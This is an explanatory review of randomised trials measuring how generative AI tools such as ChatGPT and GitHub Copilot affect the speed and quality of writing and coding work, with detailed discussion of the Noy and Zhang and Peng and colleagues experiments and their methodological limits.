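# Randomised trials of generative AI for writing and coding: time saved and accuracy lost

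## How a trial measures time saved and accuracy

Generative AI tools write text or computer code in response to instructions. Since 2022 researchers have tested whether they make people faster at their work, often with randomised controlled trials. These trials use chance to decide which people may use the tool, or which tasks they may use it for, and then compare the average results with and without it. The people who may use the tool are the AI group, and those who work without it are the control group. Most trials record how long the work takes, and most also assess its quality, though definitions of quality vary a lot.

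*AI and jobs*, a review of research on AI and employment by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), summarises the early trials. It states that these tools reliably speed up simple writing and coding tasks, "often by 20–55%" and "with few tradeoffs in accuracy or coherence", and cites four studies.

Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024), in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, found that access to the model GPT-4 cut the time law students took on four drafting tasks by an average of 22 percent. Noy and Zhang, in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, found that ChatGPT cut the time professionals took to write press releases, short reports and emails by 40 percent. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, found that freelance programmers took 55.8 percent less time on a small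 web server when they had GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as the programmer types. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *The Value, Benefits, and Concerns of Generative AI-Powered Assistance in Writing*, found that people finished short argumentative essays significantly sooner when ChatGPT wrote the first draft. They found no significant saving for creative stories, or for people who used ChatGPT only to polish their own text, and they give no overall figure comparable to those in the other studies.

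In the next paragraph of the review, Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues write that "Quality outcomes are mixed" and cite studies in which AI introduced errors or made the work less original. They also write that the Copilot trial, one of the four sources, found no measurable decline in code quality, but Peng and colleagues, who ran the trial, state that they did not examine code quality. So the summary's claim of "few tradeoffs" needs more care than its "20–55%" figure, and both depend on how the trials worked.

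### Assigning people or tasks by chance

Comparing employees who use ChatGPT with employees who don't shows little about ChatGPT's effect, because the users may be younger, more motivated or already faster. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises when the people or tasks in a study differ systematically from those left out or from those in the comparison group. Random assignment removes such differences between the groups on average, even in traits that nobody thought to measure.

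Self-selection can also bias comparisons within a randomised study. To measure how much pay people would give up for AI help, Li and colleagues offered 379 online participants a choice between $3 to write alone and a randomly drawn sum between $1.50 and $4.50 to write with ChatGPT. The offer was random, but participants chose how to write, so those who picked AI probably differed from those who didn't. For example, confident essay writers valued ChatGPT's drafting at $0.17, and less confident ones at $0.68. The researchers adjusted for confidence, pay, education and several other factors, but they couldn't adjust for differences they hadn't measured. Their time comparison is therefore weaker evidence than the other three.

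Researchers can randomly assign either people or single tasks to AI use. Peng and colleagues assigned 45 programmers to Copilot and 50 to a control group. Because programmers differ greatly in speed, a trial of this size gives an imprecise estimate. The 95 percent confidence interval, the range of effects compatible with the data, ran from 21 to 89 percent less time. Noy and Zhang reduced the noise from differences between people by having all 453 participants first write one text without AI, which gave a baseline for each person.

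Randomly assigning tasks rather than people lets the same person do some jobs with AI and some without, so differences in skill largely cancel. The research organisation METR did this with 16 experienced programmers and 246 jobs from their own projects. The two sets of jobs can still differ by chance. Lijo (2026) re-analysed the METR data in *Counting the Bandages* and found that the programmers had forecast an average of 116 minutes for the jobs on which they could use AI and 106 for the rest. Adjusting for those forecasts reduced the extra hours spent with AI from 34 percent to 24 percent. Jobs done by the same person are also not independent observations. In simulations of a similar design, Lijo found that "95 percent" intervals that ignored this contained the true value only 88 percent of the time.

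Choi and colleagues combined the two approaches. Every student did all four tasks, using GPT-4 on two randomly chosen ones, so each student worked both with and without it. But the comparison on any single task was still between different students.

All four studies are laboratory trials, meaning that the researchers recruited participants and set them the same short tasks under controlled conditions. Nobody had to visit a laboratory, and the law students worked remotely on their own schedule. A field trial gives the tool to people doing their ordinary jobs. Compared with a field trial, a laboratory trial makes it easier to attribute a difference to the tool but harder to tell whether the difference would appear at work. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues put the gains at roughly 20 to 60 percent in controlled trials and 15 to 30 percent in field trials. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative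 AI on productivity and learning* (2026) also cites the difference between standardised tasks and real-world settings as one reason results in programming are hard to combine.

### When people ignore their assignment

Some people in the AI group never open the tool, and some in the control group secretly use one. Researchers usually still compare people by the group they were randomly assigned to. This gives the intention-to-treat effect, which is the average effect of being offered the tool, whether or not people use it. Excluding people who didn't follow their assignment would bring back the selection effect, because they probably differ from those who did.

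The price is a smaller measured effect. Take a task that needs 60 minutes without AI and 36 with it, a true saving of 40 percent. Suppose 80 percent of the AI group use the tool, and so do 15 percent of the control group. The AI group then averages 0.8 × 36 + 0.2 × 60 = 40.8 minutes, and the control group 0.15 × 36 + 0.85 × 60 = 56.4. The trial reports a saving of 28 percent. In general, if the tool helps everyone equally and the offer changes nothing except use,

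measured difference = (share of AI group using AI − share of control group using AI) × effect of use.

Here that is 0.65 × 24 = 15.6 minutes, and dividing 15.6 by 0.65 recovers the full 24.

These shares are close to those in the trial by Noy and Zhang, where 80 percent of the AI group used ChatGPT on the second task, as did an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the control group. Dividing the measured saving of 11 minutes by this gap of 60 to 70 percentage points gives a saving of about 16 to 18 minutes for people who would use ChatGPT only if assigned to the AI group. Noy and Zhang therefore call their estimates lower bounds.

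Secret AI use in the control group is hard to count. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) examined control-group members who had left the experiment's web page during the task. It found direct evidence of possible AI use for 6 percent of the control group, and another 7 percent had a sudden jump in word count like those seen when people paste in AI text. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) is more reassuring about online studies in general, but a paid writing task may well tempt people to use AI more than an ordinary questionnaire does.

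Researchers sometimes regroup participants according to whether they actually used AI. In *Echoes of AI* (2025), a trial on how easily programmers can maintain AI-assisted code, one control participant admitted to using AI, and the researchers moved that person's work into the AI group. Moving one participant hardly matters, but if researchers did this routinely, the groups would depend on participants' choices rather than chance.

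Dilution also shrinks the measured effect on errors. If AI use raised the error rate from 10 percent to 20, the compliance in the example above would reduce the measured rise from 10 points to 6.5. Diluted estimates are therefore conservative about time saved, but they make the tool look safer than it is by understating the rise in errors.

People who drop out after being randomly assigned to a group can also bias the results. Peng and colleagues could compare times only for the programmers who finished, 35 in each group, and the finishers in one group may have differed from those in the other.

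### What the clock records

The simplest way to time work is to ask participants how long it took. The law students in the trial by Choi and colleagues recorded their own time, and the researchers paid them a flat fee so they would not gain by working slowly. Self-reports can cover work done anywhere, including reading and thinking away from the keyboard, but they depend on participants' memory and honesty.

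Activity logs measure time without relying on participants' own reports. Peng and colleagues timed each programmer from the creation of their copy of the project to the first submission that passed all twelve automatic tests. Noy and Zhang collected both self-reports and objective timings, and saved a snapshot of each text every minute so they could see when someone pasted in a large block. But logs can count breaks as working time. In *Echoes of AI*, 73 of 151 participants reported that they had not finished in one uninterrupted session. The researchers emailed people whose times looked doubtful and discarded 11 values above 16 hours. Screen recordings can settle many of these cases, since a viewer can separate typing from reading, waiting and absence, but someone has to watch them.

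Asking people how much time AI saved them, unlike asking how long they worked, requires them to guess about work they never did. METR's programmers overestimated their own speed-up by about 40 percentage points, as Lijo notes. The programmers who tried Copilot underestimated theirs, guessing a 35 percent gain in productivity when the measured effect was considerably larger.

The measured time saving also depends on when timing starts and stops. The law students' task times exclude the roughly two hours of training videos they watched before their first task. The stopping point matters more, because work may remain after submission. Lijo imagines two analysts who each use AI for a one-page brief that would take ninety minutes by hand. One checks the draft against the source documents, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and submits it unchecked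 after six. If a trial stops timing at submission, the careless analyst shows the larger saving, and the time someone else later spends finding the two wrong figures is not counted. A time figure therefore means little without knowing what the finished work contained.

### Scores, errors and style

Researchers measure the quality of finished work in at least three ways, and "quality" in a summary may refer to any of them.

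A quality score is a grade from human judges. Noy and Zhang had three professionals from the relevant occupation grade each text from 1 to 7 without knowing whether the writer had used AI. Their grades for the same text correlated at 0.44 on average, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The average of three such judges would correlate at about 0.7 with the average of three others. That is reliable enough to compare large groups, but not to judge a single text. In the trial by Choi and colleagues, one investigator marked every answer to a given task against a fixed rubric, also without knowing who had used AI. Using one marker keeps the standard consistent but doesn't show whether a second marker would have agreed.

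An error rate is the share of finished pieces that contain a mistake, found by checking against a known answer, a source or a test. This checking costs much more than grading. Noy and Zhang explain that they left factual accuracy out of their tasks because simple look-up questions would have felt artificial, and checking every claim in open-ended research would have exceeded their budget. The Copilot trial timed programmers until their code passed a set of tests, so every timed submission was correct by that standard. The share of programmers who finished was closer to a measure of accuracy. It was 7 percentage points higher with Copilot, but the confidence interval ran from 11 points lower to 25 points higher, so the trial could not rule out a fair-sized loss.

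An essay could score well on style and coherence even if all its facts were wrong, because both are measured from the text alone. Li and colleagues used software to count grammar and spelling mistakes, and found fewer with AI help. They measured coherence with a topic model, a program that groups an essay's words into themes and scores how often the words in each theme tend to occur together. AI help did not significantly change that score. Nobody checked the essays' facts.

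None of the four studies reports an error rate for factual claims. "Few tradeoffs in accuracy" mostly means that the researchers either did not look for inaccuracy or used a measure that would have missed much of it.

A quality score can rise while the error rate gets worse. Language models write fluent, well-organised prose whether or not the conclusion is right, and a judge sees the prose at once but must redo part of the work to find the mistake. Blind grading guards against prejudice about AI but doesn't stop polished prose from raising the score. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists superficial fluency and wordiness among the things that can inflate scores without any gain in real performance. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe a trial in which management consultants who used GPT-4 on one task gave better-rated recommendations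 in less time, but were 19 percentage points less likely to be correct.

When a tool saves time but adds errors, someone has to decide how much time an error is worth. Lijo proposes reporting the break-even error cost, which is how long each extra error would have to take to fix to cancel out the time saved. For a tool that saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks, this is 18 ÷ 0.03 = 600 minutes. If a typical error takes less than ten hours to fix, the tool saves time overall.

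### Converting between speed figures

Trials report speed in different units that are easy to confuse. Time saved is the share of the control group's time that the AI group does not need. If that share is *s*, the AI group works at 1 ÷ (1 − *s*) times the control group's speed. For a task that takes an hour without AI, the main published figures work out as follows.

| Trial | Reported result | One-hour task with AI | Change in time | Speed |
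| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noy and Zhang, writing | 40% less time | 36 minutes | −40% | 1.67 times |
| Peng and colleagues, web server | 55.8% less time | 26.5 minutes | −55.8% | 2.26 times |
| Cui and colleagues, programmers at three companies | 26% more tasks a week | 47.6 minutes | −21% | 1.26 times |
| METR, experienced programmers | 19% more time | 71.4 minutes | +19% | 0.84 times |

The company figure comes from del Rio-Chanona and colleagues. Converting it to a 21 percent time saving per task assumes that the programmers worked the same hours on tasks of the same size with and without AI. If they split their work into smaller tasks when they had AI, the true saving per task is below 21 percent.

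The result can also depend on whether a trial averages the change in each task or compares total time. Suppose AI stretches a 10-minute task to 15 minutes and shortens a 100-minute task to 80. The average of the two ratios is 1.15, an apparent slowdown of 15 percent, but total time falls from 110 minutes to 95, a saving of 14 percent. The average ratio describes the effect on a typical task, while the total describes the effect on hours worked. METR's 19 percent is an average of ratios (a geometric mean), and Lijo gets 24 percent from the same data by comparing total hours.

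Loose wording also blurs the difference between a cut in time and an increase in speed. Peng and colleagues call their result "55.8% faster" and later treat it as a 55.8 percent increase in productivity, but someone who needs 55.8 percent less time gets through 126 percent more work per hour. The review's range of 20 to 55 percent is ambiguous in the same way. It is based on cuts in time, so it corresponds to working at 1.25 to 2.2 times the speed. A reader who took it as an increase in speed would expect only 17 to 35 percent less time.

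## Professional writing with ChatGPT: the 2023 experiment by Noy and Zhang

The review's largest time saving for writing comes from an online experiment that Noy and Zhang, two economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran in January and February 2023, about two months after ChatGPT's release. They released a working paper on 444 participants that March and published the final version, with 453 participants, in *Science* in July. Some numbers changed between versions, and one change affects how to interpret the result.

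### Tasks, pay and graders

Noy and Zhang recruited marketers, grant writers, consultants, data analysts, human resources professionals and managers through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant did two writing tasks from their own occupation, designed to take 20 to 30 minutes. MIT News' *Study finds ChatGPT boosts worker productivity for some writing tasks* lists examples including an email about a company's reorganisation and a plan for analysing customer data to decide who should get push notifications. Most participants said they had done similar work before.

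Between the two tasks, half of the participants signed up for ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and received some guidance on using it. They could choose whether to use it on the second task. The other half, the control group, signed up for Overleaf, an editor for scientific documents, so that signing up took both groups about the same effort. Fewer than 5 percent of the control group used Overleaf for the second task.

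Everyone received $10 plus a bonus of up to $14 that depended on their grades. In the AEA RCT Registry, where economists file plans for experiments in advance, the researchers describe three pay schemes. Forty percent of participants earned $1 for each point on the seven-point grading scale. Another 40 percent had the same terms plus $3 for a grade of 6 or 7. The remaining 20 percent had to spend exactly 15 minutes on each task, and would lose their bonus if the log of their typing showed that they had stopped working. The researchers fixed the time because people with a helpful tool can either finish sooner or use the time saved to write something better. When people can choose, a difference in grades reflects both the tool and how much effort they decided to make.

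The three blind graders gave each text an overall grade and separate grades for writing quality, content quality and originality. Each grader earned $16 for a session of up to 14 texts, plus up to $8 if their grades closely matched those of the other graders.

### What changed between the two versions

The table compares Noy and Zhang's working paper with the published article. A standard deviation (SD) measures how much individual results vary, so a rise of 0.45 SD is slightly less than half the typical spread.

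| Measure | Working paper, March 2023 | *Science* article, July 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 444 | 453 |
| Average time on second task, control and AI group | 27 and 17 minutes | 27 and 17 minutes |
| Time saved, as reported | 10 minutes, 37% | 11 minutes, 40% |
| Rise in grades | 0.45 SD | 0.45 SD, 18% |
| Rise in grades when everyone took 15 minutes | 0.39 SD, not significant | 0.33 SD, not significant |
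| Reported submitting ChatGPT's first output unedited | 68% | 33% |
| Time active after pasting | 3 minutes, whole AI group | 3.3 minutes, those who reported editing |

The unadjusted averages are the same in both versions. The published figure of 40 percent seems to come from the 11-minute estimate, which adjusts for how long each person took to write the first text.

The 18 percent figure for the rise in grades depends on where the grading scale starts. The unadjusted average in the published article rose from 3.80 to 4.53 on a scale from 1 to 7, and the same rise would be 26 percent on a scale from 0 to 6. A gain of about 0.7 grade points is a clearer measure. Grades for writing, content and originality all rose by similar amounts.

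The time saving was about the same whether or not people could earn the extra $3 for a high grade, so participants were not simply trading quality for speed. More people dropped out of the AI group (11 percent) than the control group (6 percent), but Noy and Zhang report that the results held when they allowed for dropouts differing from other participants.

The evidence from the 15-minute arm is weaker because the arm had only about 90 people and its two groups had started with different average grades. Control participants in the rest of the experiment also took almost twice that long, so this arm compared people using ChatGPT with people writing in a hurry without it.

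### How ChatGPT saved the time

Most people in the AI group pasted in ChatGPT's output. In the working paper, 68 percent of the group reported submitting its first output without editing it. In the *Science* article that share is 33 percent, and another 53 percent reported editing the output before they submitted it. The article's main text doesn't explain the difference. The 68 percent figure still circulates but is best treated as superseded.

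Participants who reported editing did very little of it. After a large block of text first appeared in their document, they were active for 3.3 minutes on average, and most for two minutes or less. Noy and Zhang found most of the edits superficial, such as filling in a placeholder or moving a sentence.

Participants' own accounts suggest that they spent longer editing with ChatGPT than the three minutes estimated from the minute-by-minute snapshots. Noy and Zhang asked them to divide their time on each task into brainstorming, rough drafting and editing. Editing took about a quarter of the time before anyone had ChatGPT. Its share more than doubled with ChatGPT, to about nine minutes of a 17-minute task. Part of the gap may be reading, since someone who read a draft closely and changed nothing would probably have looked idle in the snapshots. Three minutes is therefore a fair estimate of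 how long people spent changing the text, but they may have spent longer checking it.

Whatever participants did after pasting in ChatGPT's text, it didn't improve their grades. Those who stayed active longer got no better grades than those who submitted at once. That comparison is weak on its own, since people may have worked longer on drafts that started out worse. But the researchers also had graders score some raw ChatGPT output, and participants who had used ChatGPT scored no higher on average than the raw output did.

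A further test suggests that people valued ChatGPT for more than speed. The researchers showed 30 percent of the AI group their own first-task text, written without ChatGPT, and let them revise it with ChatGPT. In the published version, 19 percent replaced their own text with ChatGPT's and 17 percent used ChatGPT to edit it.

### Weak and strong writers

ChatGPT helped weaker writers more. People with low grades on the first text gained one to two points on the second and saved about ten minutes. Those with high grades saved about as much time, but their grades did not change. Each extra point on the first text was associated with 0.41 extra points on the second in the control group and 0.14 in the AI group.

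Participants could have produced almost the same numbers just by pasting in ChatGPT's output, so the result doesn't show that ChatGPT taught weak writers to write. If the 80 percent of the AI group who used ChatGPT all submitted text whose quality was unrelated to their own skill, and the other 20 percent wrote as the control group did, the expected figure for the whole group would be 0.2 × 0.41 = 0.08. This calculation relies on Noy and Zhang's finding that the decision to use ChatGPT was unrelated to a person's first grade. The measured figure of 0.14 is close to 0.08, which is well within its margin of error.

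If weak and strong writers both submit the model's text, their grades converge because the graders are assessing the model's writing. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues call this "passive pasting" and suggest that employers may respond by automating such tasks. Noy and Zhang's working paper concluded that ChatGPT mostly replaced workers' effort. The more cautious published article leaves open whether the tool will displace writers or make them more productive.

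A later trial, *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, also tested how people performed after losing access to the AI. In it, 1,174 adults in Argentina answered an email from a fictional boss about a business problem, some with an assistant running GPT-4.1. The better-educated group scored 0.55 SD higher than the less-educated group without AI, but only 0.14 SD higher with it. Everyone then answered questions about the problem without help. Among those who had used AI, the gap widened to 0.20 SD, though the less-educated AI users still did slightly better than less-educated people who had never had the assistant. Participants who relied heavily on the assistant did well on the email even if they put in little effort, but only those who had also worked hard did markedly better on the later questions. Participants chose how much to rely on the assistant and how hard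 to work, so these last two comparisons are weaker evidence than the rest.

### What the grades can show about truth

Noy and Zhang's procedure would not have reliably caught false statements. Their plan in the AEA RCT Registry was for graders to spend about five minutes on each text. In that time a careful reader can notice that a report contradicts the instructions, but will rarely discover that a statistic is invented. The graders' bonus also gave them no reason to check facts, because a grader who looked up a claim, found it false and marked the text down would have moved away from the other two graders' scores and probably lost money.

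Graders agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.44), but this matters less in a comparison of large groups, so it is safe to conclude that professionals in these occupations preferred the AI group's texts. Higher agreement would have made that conclusion more precise, but it would still not have shown whether the texts were accurate.

The graders didn't score coherence separately, but they would presumably have given incoherent texts lower marks for writing quality, and those marks were higher with ChatGPT. This is decent evidence that short business texts written with ChatGPT were at least as coherent as those written without it.

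In their *Science* article, Noy and Zhang acknowledge that the tasks required neither knowledge of a particular company nor "precise factual accuracy", and that this version of ChatGPT was not a reliable source of facts. They also point out that short, self-contained instructions are easy to paste into a chatbot, and that paying for grades encourages people to produce generic good prose quickly. They expect fact-checking to reduce the time saved in real jobs, though they suspect that ChatGPT will often still be useful. Noy told MIT News that the speed benefits would be smaller in practice "because you need to spend time fact-checking and writing the prompts". ChatGPT saved 11 minutes in the experiment, so it would make a job slower if the text needed over 11 minutes more checking than one written by hand.

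In a follow-up survey two weeks after the experiment, 34 percent of the AI group said they had used ChatGPT in their job in the past week, compared with 18 percent of the control group. After two months, the shares were 42 and 27 percent. But users now rated its usefulness at 3.66 out of 5, down from 4.4 in the experiment. About a third of those who weren't using it said it was no use in their job, mostly because it lacked information about their company or customers.

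### Other writing trials

Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2023), in *No Great Equalizer*, came closer to measuring accuracy. In July 2023 they gave three short tasks to 1,041 British adults from a wide range of occupations. They randomly encouraged about half of them to use ChatGPT and told the rest not to use AI. The first two tasks were to improve a rude, badly spelled email and to judge how persuasive two opposing texts on universal basic income were. The third, where an answer could be plainly wrong, was to answer three questions about a difficult passage from a practice law school admission test.

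The AI group was faster on all three tasks, by 0.32 to 0.69 SD, and got better grades on all three. Grades improved most on the difficult passage, by 1.4 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.8 for the email and 0.4 for the judgement of the two texts. The passage was the only task with fairly definite right answers, so AI raised accuracy there as well as speed. This counts in favour of the review's summary, with two reservations. The passage came from a publicly available practice test, so it and its answers may have been in the model's training data. The researchers also used GPT-4 to grade the answers. Two of them each regraded 100 answers and agreed with GPT-4 about as often as with each other, but good average agreement could still hide a small, consistent bias towards text from a related model. Because the passage was supplied, the task tested reading, and asking a chatbot for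 facts from memory carries a different risk.

Haslberger and colleagues found that ChatGPT did not narrow the gap between more and less educated people, which seems to contradict the Argentinian trial. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* attributes this to there being no gap to close in the British trial, where education made no difference to how well people did without AI.

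Li and colleagues estimated a smaller time saving in their experiment on essays and stories. Their statistical model predicts that an average participant would take 13.7 minutes to write alone for $3, and 11.3 minutes to work from a ChatGPT draft for $2.15. That is 18 percent less time, but the lower pay may explain some of the difference, and the figure combines essays and stories. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues cite this experiment as showing that participants wrote both essays and stories faster, although the saving for stories was not significant.

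Li and colleagues also asked participants whether they would take responsibility if someone criticised their text for containing misinformation. Those who had worked from a ChatGPT draft were less willing than those who had written alone, for both essays and stories. Nobody measured whether they also checked less, but people probably don't put much work into verifying a text they don't feel answerable for.

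The largest time saving comes from the study with the weakest design. Carnegie Mellon University describes how Jordan Usdan, who taught a course on generative AI there in spring 2024, had 27 students write a policy memo without AI and later another with it. They reported spending 192 minutes on the first and 67 on the second, a drop that the university gives as 64.5 percent, and the average grade rose from B+ to A. Usdan randomised which of two equivalent scenarios each student got first, but the AI memo always came second, so this is a before-and-after comparison and not a randomised trial of AI use. By the second memo, the students had already written one and attended several classes on using AI. They also timed themselves. The university warns in its summary that practice may explain part of both gains. In the journal version, Connell Pensky and Chang report a time saving of 56.7 percent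 and a rise from A- to A.

In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) had 200 people write a short story of 250 to 350 words, half of them with a newer model, GPT-5 mini. They offered some participants a bonus for originality, which only the most original quarter could win, and others a bonus for technical quality, which anyone could earn by meeting a set standard. The AI group spent 18.6 minutes writing, about 10 percent less than the control group's 20.6.

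Jo and Raghavan suggest that the bonuses discouraged people from using AI just to finish early, and that reading and revising its output takes time. The bonuses can't fully explain the result, since Noy and Zhang also paid for quality and found a saving four times as large. The time limit and the choice of task probably matter more. Participants had 20 minutes to write a story, plus five more if it was still too long or too short, so the limit may have cut off the slowest writers in the control group and hidden part of the saving. AI also seems to save less time on stories, as Li and colleagues had already found with an older model. People usually want a story to be their own, so they are less willing to accept a competent AI draft than they would be for a business email.

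AI does not always improve grades either. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates read about an unfamiliar topic and write an analytical essay under supervision, with or without AI. Access to AI raised their scores on a knowledge test straight afterwards by 0.27 SD but had little effect on the quality of their essays.

### Texts that resemble one another

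In Doshi and Hauser's *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (2024), some writers of very short stories could get ideas from a language model. Readers judged their stories more creative, better written and more enjoyable, and the less creative writers gained most. But the stories written with AI ideas were more similar to one another than those written without, a drawback of AI help that can't be seen in any single text.

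Researchers usually measure this with an embedding model, a program that turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meaning or style get similar lists. They compare each text with every other text from the same group and average the results. On such measures, Li and colleagues found that essays and stories became less varied when ChatGPT wrote the first draft, but they found no such loss when it only polished people's own writing.

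Jo and Raghavan recorded every text every five seconds to track how similar the texts were as people worked. In a second experiment, 400 people wrote a pitch for a digital camera. Most AI users asked for at least one complete draft (91 percent for the stories, 83 percent for the pitches), and these first drafts were very alike. Many of the stories opened with someone waking up. The drafts were 43 percent more similar than the submitted texts, so editing restored much of the variety, but the AI group's final texts were still significantly more alike than the control group's in 19 of 28 tests.

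For the camera pitches, people in the AI group who were offered a bonus for originality kept less of the model's wording than those rewarded for technical quality, typically about 67 percent compared with 87 percent. Their pitches were more varied on six of seven embedding measures but somewhat lower in technical quality. In the smaller story experiment, the difference was in the same direction but was not significant.

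These results suggest a different interpretation of the originality grades in Noy and Zhang's experiment. Those grades rose even though most of the AI group submitted ChatGPT's output with few or no changes. A grader who judges texts one at a time can find each of them fresh even if hundreds of other people have submitted something similar. Doshi and Hauser compare the situation to a social dilemma, in which each writer does better by using AI while readers as a whole get a narrower range of stories.

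## Building a web server with GitHub Copilot: the 2022 experiment by Peng and co-authors

Peng and colleagues found the largest time saving of the four studies behind the review's summary. They ran their programming trial in May and June 2022, just before GitHub made Copilot generally available. Copilot then offered code completion, using Codex, an OpenAI model trained on public code, to suggest the next few lines or a whole function, which the programmer could accept or ignore. Many programmers now use coding agents instead, which plan the work, edit files and run tests with little step-by-step direction. This trial and the two other Copilot studies described below are therefore evidence about an older kind of tool.

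### A small task with full instructions

The researchers advertised on Upwork, a website for hiring freelancers. They made 166 offers, and 95 programmers accepted before learning which group they would be in. Most of those who finished were aged 25 to 34 and came from India or Pakistan. They had six years' coding experience on average, and their median income was between $10,000 and $19,000 a year. The AI group watched a one-minute video about Copilot. Both groups could search the web as usual and use Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions.

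The task was to write a toy HTTP server in JavaScript. HTTP is the set of rules by which a browser asks for a page and a server sends it back. The program only had to read a request as a piece of text and produce the right text in reply, without handling network connections as a real server does. If the request was for a file in a particular folder, the reply had to contain that file. If the file was missing, or the request was malformed or of an unsupported type, the reply had to give the matching error code.

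The task was very well suited to code completion. Simple web servers are a common exercise, so Codex's training data probably included many. The program was short and didn't depend on a larger project. Programmers can steer Copilot by writing comments, because it bases its suggestions on the surrounding text, and the researchers had already put the full instructions in a comment at the top of a code file.

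Lobentanzer (2026) argues in *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* that such self-contained tasks measure what a tool can do when the work needs little context, and company trials of the same kind of tool found smaller gains.

Participants' pay fell progressively from $160 for finishing within 30 minutes to $20 for taking more than 150. They earned nothing extra for tidy or secure code. After 150 minutes they had little reason to hurry, since the pay no longer fell. The control group averaged 161 minutes, so the pay scale may have lengthened some of its slowest times.

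### How firm the 55.8 percent is

Finishers in the AI group averaged 71 minutes, 90 fewer than finishers in the control group. That comparison leaves out the 25 people who didn't finish, 10 in the AI group and 15 in the control group. GitHub's *Research* (2022), the company's first account of the trial, gives the success rates as 78 and 70 percent. The 7-point difference was not statistically significant.

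Leaving out unfinished attempts could bias the result in either direction. If the people who gave up were mostly slow, the control group lost more slow members than the Copilot group, and the true saving is larger than 55.8 percent. But if some people gave up because Copilot's suggestions misled them, the average leaves out the tool's worst results. Counting every unfinished attempt as taking a set maximum time would have kept all 95 people in the comparison.

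Five people in the AI group never completed their Copilot sign-up and started the task without it. Peng and colleagues appear to have kept them in the AI group, which preserves the random assignment and, if anything, makes the measured time saving smaller.

Four very slow finishers, all in the control group, also affect the average. Each took more than 300 minutes. Peng and colleagues report that their results hold without these four, but the saving must be smaller. The 35 control times add up to about 5,630 minutes. Without the four slowest, which total more than 1,200 minutes, the other 31 average at most 143 minutes, so the saving is at most 50 percent.

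The interval for the time saved, 21 to 89 percent, matters more than the single estimate. At those limits, a job that takes 161 minutes without Copilot would take between 127 and 18 minutes with it. Because the whole interval is above zero, the trial is good evidence that Copilot saved time on this task, but weak evidence of how much. A cautious manager would plan on a saving of about a fifth, and only for similar tasks.

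The 55.8 percent figure may also be too high. The margin of error was 34 points either way, so a trial this noisy could find a statistically significant saving only if it measured at least 34 percent. Small trials that reach such a high threshold tend to overestimate the effect, because some reach it only when chance inflates their results.

The later paper *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* combines 16 estimates of how AI affects programmers' productivity. The average gain is 0.33 standard deviations (interval 0.09 to 0.58), compared with roughly 0.8 in the Copilot trial. The estimates vary far more than chance would explain. If the true effects follow a normal distribution with the estimated spread, productivity would fall in about a quarter of settings.

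Three of the four researchers worked for the companies behind Copilot. Peng was at Microsoft, which owns GitHub, and Kalliamvakou and Cihon were at GitHub. The fourth, Demirer, was at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Random assignment and automatic timing made it hard for them to influence the measurements, even unintentionally. They had much more freedom in choosing the task, and that choice probably had a larger effect on the result.

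### Which programmers gained most

Peng and colleagues tested whether eight characteristics changed how much time Copilot saved. The table shows the three with the clearest results. A p-value is the probability of seeing a pattern at least this strong if the characteristic made no difference.

| Characteristic | Estimated change in minutes saved | Approximate 95% interval | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
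| Each extra hour of coding per day | 12 more | 2 to 21 more | 0.017 |
| Aged 25 to 44 | 75 more | 8 to 142 more | 0.030 |
| Each extra year of experience | 8 fewer | 17 fewer to 0.5 more | 0.063 |

These results are much less reliable than the estimate of the average saving. For example, the true difference by age could be anywhere from trivial to larger than the average saving. The group of "older" programmers, who gained more, also starts at only 25.

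If none of the eight characteristics tested mattered and the tests were independent, at least one would still be significant at the usual 5 percent level about a third of the time (1 − 0.95⁸ = 0.34). At least two would be significant about 6 percent of the time, so there may be a real difference among them. But none of the eight results has a p-value below 0.006, the threshold under a standard correction for running eight tests (0.05 ÷ 8).

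The most frequently repeated finding is the one about experience, which Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues use as evidence that AI narrows skill gaps in simple programming. It is plausible and resembles what Noy and Zhang found for weaker writers, but in this trial it is not statistically significant even at the usual 5 percent level.

### What twelve tests can show about quality

Peng and colleagues did not examine code quality, and GitHub said in its first account of the trial that it was still looking into the question. The review's phrase "no measurable decline in code quality" may therefore be based on the similar success rates. But those rates measure only how many people finished, and the twelve tests could not reveal differences in quality among the programs that passed.

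Security is one example. If someone requests a file called "../passwords.txt", the two dots mean "go up one folder", so a server that doesn't check for this could leave its public folder and send a private file. Peng and colleagues didn't mention this well-known flaw in their instructions, and they told participants that they didn't need to validate the request's headers, so a program could follow every instruction and still have the flaw.

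The tests also did not measure readability. One long function full of repeated code can pass them as easily as a well-organised program, but the next programmer will take longer to understand and change it. Participants could also see the tests and submit as often as they liked, so they could keep adjusting their code until it handled those twelve cases. Later studies tested the security and maintainability of AI-assisted code directly.

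### A small study with no clear saving

Vaithilingam, Zhang and Glassman (2022), in *Expectation vs. Experience*, had already reported a less favourable result. They recruited 24 people, nearly all of them students, through two universities. Each did one short Python task with Copilot and another with Intellisense, an older tool that suggests one word or symbol at a time. The easiest task was to delete two columns from a data file, the next was to collect all the links on a web page, and the hardest was to draw a chart to a precise specification. The researchers randomised the order of tasks and tools and allowed 20 minutes per task.

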